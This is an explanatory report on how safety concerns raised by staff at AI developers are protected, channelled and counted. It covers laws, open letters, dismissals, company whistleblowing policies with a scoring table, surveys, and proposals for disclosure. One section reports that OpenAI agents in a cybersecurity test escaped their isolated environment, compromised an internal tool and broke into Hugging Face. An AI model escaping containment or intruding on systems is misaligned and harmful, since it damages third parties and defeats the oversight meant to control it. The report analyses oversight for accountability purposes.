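Staff can report to the European AI Office through an online tool. Since August 2026, the office has been able to enforce the EU's rules for the most capable models. Those rules start at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so they could cover more companies. Because one office receives the reports, it could count them by company, much as the NRC counts allegations by site. METR writes that the EU's whistleblower directive protects employees whose contracts fall under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco would not normally have that protection,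 so the office would probably hear mostly from staff in Europe.

Concerns about one company could therefore go to authorities in California, Illinois, Washington and Brussels, none of which would have the full count. California may pass covered employees' reports to the federal government, but no federal body has established responsibility for these risks, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The federal government has instead opposed state laws on frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could end California's count before there were enough years of data to know what number is normal.

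## What is known about staff concerns at AI developers

None of the leading AI developers seems to publish how many safety concerns its staff raise. There also seems to be no public survey, with a known response rate, of whether AI staff feel free to raise them. Until California issues its first summary, outsiders must rely on open letters, resignations, leaks and the wording of company policies. The most informative case so far is at OpenAI, where two employees reportedly warned executives about weak monitoring of models under test, months before OpenAI models attacked another company. A count of concerns would probably not have drawn attention to that warning.

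### Public warnings and departures

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity when he left OpenAI in 2024, because he would not sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. OpenAI required departing employees to sign such agreements to keep equity they had already earned. It dropped the policy after press coverage, and whistleblowers also asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate, according to the news outlet The Information.

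These terms make the earlier public record hard to interpret. If few former employees criticised OpenAI before May 2024, the others may have had few complaints or may have wanted to keep their shares. Any later increase in criticism would partly reflect the end of the policy.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not illegal. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and outside organisations. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were one current and one former Google DeepMind employee, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders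 demand AI whistleblower protections*.

Signature counts are an unreliable way to compare companies. OpenAI had by far the most, but its 11 signatures are not 11 independent reports, because the letter came a month after the dispute over equity and people who organise open letters tend to recruit colleagues they know. Worry about safety was probably not confined to OpenAI. Three months before the letter, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report commissioned by the US government that found significant concerns among workers at several leading companies.

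*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned within about a week of each other in February 2026, warning of risks. Ordinary turnover could also produce departures this close together, so the timing is weaker evidence than it looks. To use invented numbers, if the two companies employed 300 safety researchers between them and 15 percent left each year for ordinary reasons, such as a better offer or a new company of their own, there would be 45 departures a year, or nearly one a week. The public warnings are more informative than the departures, but they come late, because people usually resign over a disagreement after they have lost it.

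Dismissals are even harder to interpret. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The product was a planned erotica feature for ChatGPT, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and that she had discriminated against a male employee, an accusation she denies.

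If her concern had been about nuclear safety, the case might well have passed the NRC's four-part test, since she raised a concern and OpenAI knew about it and soon dismissed her. SB 53 would probably not have covered her concern, because the feature did not threaten the kind of catastrophe the law describes. The public evidence doesn't settle whose account is right. But the dismissal could have a chilling effect even if OpenAI's account is correct, because her colleagues don't know which account is right either. Sayidali and colleagues similarly argue that the near-impossibility of proving retaliation is a message to everyone still at the company.

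The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit founded in Berlin, has compared six cases in which the whistleblower's name is public. All six people tried internal channels before going outside, as nuclear plant workers usually do, and in every case the company changed something afterwards. That consistency may largely reflect which cases become well known, since warnings that had no effect are less likely to be remembered. The comparison also leaves out people whose concerns the company dealt with quietly and people who gave up.

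The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found no reported whistleblower cases, retaliation or leaks at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and no public whistleblowing policies either. It rated the quality of their whistleblowing arrangements at 0, 0 and 0.5 out of 10, respectively. In its guidance, the institute counts few public leaks as a good sign because it assumes the company is addressing issues internally, but little supports that assumption for these three companies.

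### What companies say about their internal channels

OpenAI was the first major developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that this followed a damaging public row and questions how much of the policy was public relations. Since April 2024, the company has had an Integrity Line that employees can use anonymously at any hour. OpenAI (2026) says that its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and that "certain issues may also be shared" with the board's audit committee. That wording lets the company decide which reports reach directors, although SB 53 now requires it to tell them more about the concerns the law covers.

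The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reports that Anthropic told the institute in late 2025 that its whistleblowing policy was not public. Anthropic published one soon afterwards. AIWI notes that the published policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety framework, and leaves other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not published. Employees can report anonymously through NAVEX, a hotline company. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. An overseer would need to know which of these three channels a count of concerns came from, because a suggestion in a forum is very different from an anonymous report of a broken commitment.

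Google DeepMind has no public whistleblower policy of its own and relies on Google's code of conduct, which lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation. Meta's code refers to a whistleblower policy that outsiders cannot obtain. Meta is also writing a procedure for AI risks that will allow anonymous reports and send every report to an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. A report criticising one of those two officers would therefore go to that officer unless the final procedure includes an exception.

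xAI has no public policy either. When the institute asked why, the company answered that the policy applies only to xAI employees, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025). That isn't much of a reason, since the same is true of most staff policies that companies publish.

The institute scored the companies from 0 to 10 on 29 features of a good whistleblowing system. The table shows the overall scores and some of the details from July 2026. The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

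| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, late 2025 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Overall, July 2026 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Anonymous reporting with secure replies | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate channel for concerns about executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent person or team receives reports | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Feedback within three months | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
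| Regular measures of effectiveness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero can mean that a company lacks the feature or that the institute found no information about it. This ambiguity matters most for anonymous reporting, because large developers need a secure way to reply to reporters in order to send the monthly updates that SB 53 requires.

Meta's score more than doubled in about eight months, but this doesn't show that its employees became safer. Meta is not listed among the companies that answered the institute's questionnaire in late 2025, whereas its 2026 score draws on answers the company gave. The institute also wrote that Meta's conduct undermined its policy scores. Meta has used a non-disparagement agreement to stop a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

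Ratings also depend heavily on what the rater looks for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 75 percent for "speak-up culture," while the institute gave the company 1.0 out of 10. Neither rating measured whether anyone at xAI speaks up. The first was based on two sentences in xAI's safety framework that promise anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. For the second, the institute looked for the mechanisms that would make such promises work.

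No published count of internal reports seems to exist for any of these five companies. AIWI's *AI Companies* marks OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral "No" for publishing outcomes, in a table that predates Anthropic's policy. In its 2026 scores, the institute gave all nine companies it rated a zero for measuring effectiveness. It does name Microsoft, which also develops AI, among large companies that are open about their whistleblowing systems, and it gives annual statistics as one example of such openness. But a figure for all of Microsoft would probably reveal little about its AI staff.

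### Surveys of AI staff

The institute's index sets a benchmark for a good reporting culture. A company should have at least one anonymous survey in which 70 percent or more of staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear," and no credible retaliation cases in the past 24 months. The index cites no such survey for any developer.

The 70 percent figure looks too lenient. At Davis-Besse in 2003, 70 percent of workers said they felt free to raise concerns with management, while the NRC was keeping the reactor shut until its safety culture improved. A company-wide average can also be high when the people who matter most are afraid to speak. If a developer had 5,000 employees and only the 200 who worked on safety were afraid to speak, 96 percent of its staff would still agree with the statement.

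AIWI and Coventry University have designed an anonymous survey that should help. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can answer questions about what concerns they could raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels they know about. AIWI plans to publish a report but does not seem to have released any results yet.

AIWI's results, when they appear, will not be comparable with those of the nuclear surveys. In 2010 the industry surveyed a random sample of nuclear workers and knew how many had not replied, whereas AIWI's respondents choose themselves, so there will be no meaningful response rate. Every question is optional, including which company the person works for, and AIWI says it will not compare or rank companies. These rules are a sensible way to reassure frightened people, but they mean the survey can't identify a company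 that is getting worse.

AIWI also has to check that respondents work at AI companies. It plans to do this through its recruitment methods, questions that only insiders could answer, and signs of inconsistent behaviour. On its page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection," but also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. These statements may refer to different kinds of data, but together they might deter nervous employees, whom AIWI most needs to reach.

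The survey that Ganz and Koch described also relied on people who chose to answer, and it asked about trust in the government, not fear of one's own managers. A developer could run a better survey itself. xAI's framework already mentions surveying employees for their forecasts of AI capabilities and benchmark results. Adding a few questions about raising concerns would take little effort, though staff might not trust a survey run by their employer.

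### Did OpenAI staff give warning before the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Several investigations have since found technical warning signs. The evidence that employees had raised concerns comes mainly from journalists.

According to a technical report by OpenAI, agents used Artifactory, a software tool on the company's internal network, to communicate with one another in unexpected ways in May, and in early July agents compromised the same tool and caused an outage. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs in the weeks before the attack. Somebody must have noticed the outage, but that doesn't show that anyone recognised a safety problem and reported it.

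For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a contractor spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done and why. They were not there to study how managers had treated their employees' concerns. METR has since argued that independent investigators of such incidents need to be able to interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. NRC inspectors routinely interview staff, which is how they found the chilled department at Saint Lucie.

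California's lawsuit of 16 November alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs that its agents had escaped and that its culture put growth ahead of safety, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. Her account of the complaint mentions no warnings from employees. The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable," according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, but this does not imply that anyone had warned the company. Florida's lawsuit of June 2026 does accuse OpenAI of ignoring internal safety warnings (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but it was filed before the attack and concerns harm to ChatGPT's users.

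OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, including a technical report and a separate independent report. It argues that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab."

The direct evidence of a staff warning is a New York Times report of 29 September. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces its opening. According to the report, two employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols.

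The reporters saw the messages, which is fairly strong evidence that the warning existed. The evidence that nothing changed afterwards is weaker, since it comes only from the workers. The newspaper wrote that executives ignored the two employees, but the executives did reply, so "overruled" would be more accurate. It is also unclear how many other warnings OpenAI's executives received in the same months about dangers that never materialised. If there were dozens, overlooking this one would be easier to understand.

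A count would include the two emails only if somebody logged them as concerns, and people who write directly to executives often don't also fill in a form. Even if the company had logged both, they would not have stood out, because a company of 5,000 people would receive about 150 reports a year on all subjects at the average rate among NAVEX's customers, which is about 3 per 100 employees. There is no sign in the published accounts that either employee went to a regulator, so an overseer who counted external reports might have seen nothing.

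The executives' reply was much more informative than the number of emails. NRC inspectors ask workers how managers react when a safety concern threatens a production goal, and these two employees could have described such a reaction. An inspector who interviewed a few people on the testing teams in the spring might well have heard about it. The warning was also about monitoring, which would have been easy to check.

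OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint. An overseer would have some idea of how much staff were noticing and passing on if it knew how many of those incidents employees had reported and how many were found through automatic monitoring or complaints from outsiders. The state says that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, so that comparison is not yet possible.

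### Proposals to publish figures, and the objections

In 2025, AIWI campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and then to publish data on how well their whistleblowing systems work. *Call on AI Companies*, which sets out the campaign, describes this as an improvement on the margin rather than a "silver bullet." The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

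The Future of Life Institute's highest level of transparency would require a developer to publish:

- the number of reports, their topics and what the company did about them
- the share of reports that were anonymous and the share of outcomes that employees appealed
- how many employees know about the system and trust it, and how satisfied whistleblowers were.

This is better than a total alone. If reports and trust both fell, for instance, the company would have difficulty presenting the drop in reports as good news. But the company would collect and publish the figures itself, so it could make them look better by classifying awkward reports as something else.

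One objection to disclosure is that people on small teams could be identified. If a developer disclosed one report about biological-risk testing and six people did that work, all six would be obvious suspects. A company-wide total would carry much less risk, but most of the reports in it would probably concern harassment, expenses and other ordinary matters. Reporting "fewer than five" for each sensitive topic would protect people better, but it would hide a rise from one report to four. Giving exact figures to a regulator in confidence seems a better compromise, and the companies that SB 53 covers should already have many of these figures, because their directors must receive the reports every quarter.

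Companies could also object that a disagreement over policy is not a safety defect. A Google DeepMind engineer has claimed in a UK employment tribunal that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his claim. A count that included every such protest would rise and fall with political events, so it could instead be limited to concerns about a particular model, test, safeguard or published commitment. People would still disagree about what to include, because a complaint that managers are rushing a release is partly about strategy and partly about safety. The warning that OpenAI's executives reportedly overruled was of this kind, so a strict definition could have excluded it.

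The Information reports that AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. This may be a reasonable worry about what a whistleblower could disclose, but it is a poor argument against publishing numbers, such as how many safety reports a developer received, because they would not help anyone copy a model.

Two federal proposals would probably increase the number of external reports, but they would not require companies to publish anything more. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public or to national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 two senators proposed a similar measure, which would also protect contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and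 colleagues support the proposals but want Congress to close several gaps. If either became law, an overseer would have to avoid mistaking a rise in reports caused by the new protection for a decline in safety.

Equity can discourage employees from raising concerns, and better legal protection does not solve this. OpenAI no longer threatens to take back the shares of critics, but employees who own part of a company still lose money if a report delays a product and alarms investors. Someone with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 on paper if the company's value fell by 5 percent. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) identifies two things that can lead staff to censor themselves, the collective reward of a rising company valuation and worries about breaching confidentiality agreements. Even if no manager has threatened them, staff could therefore stop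 reporting concerns just before a large share sale or a major release, when a warning would be most valuable.

The paper suggests that companies use anonymous surveys and private interviews, and explain to staff exactly what their confidentiality agreements cover. It also suggests financial bonuses for compliance, which might offset some of the incentive to stay quiet. But the bonuses would strengthen that incentive if a company judged compliance by how few problems its staff reported.
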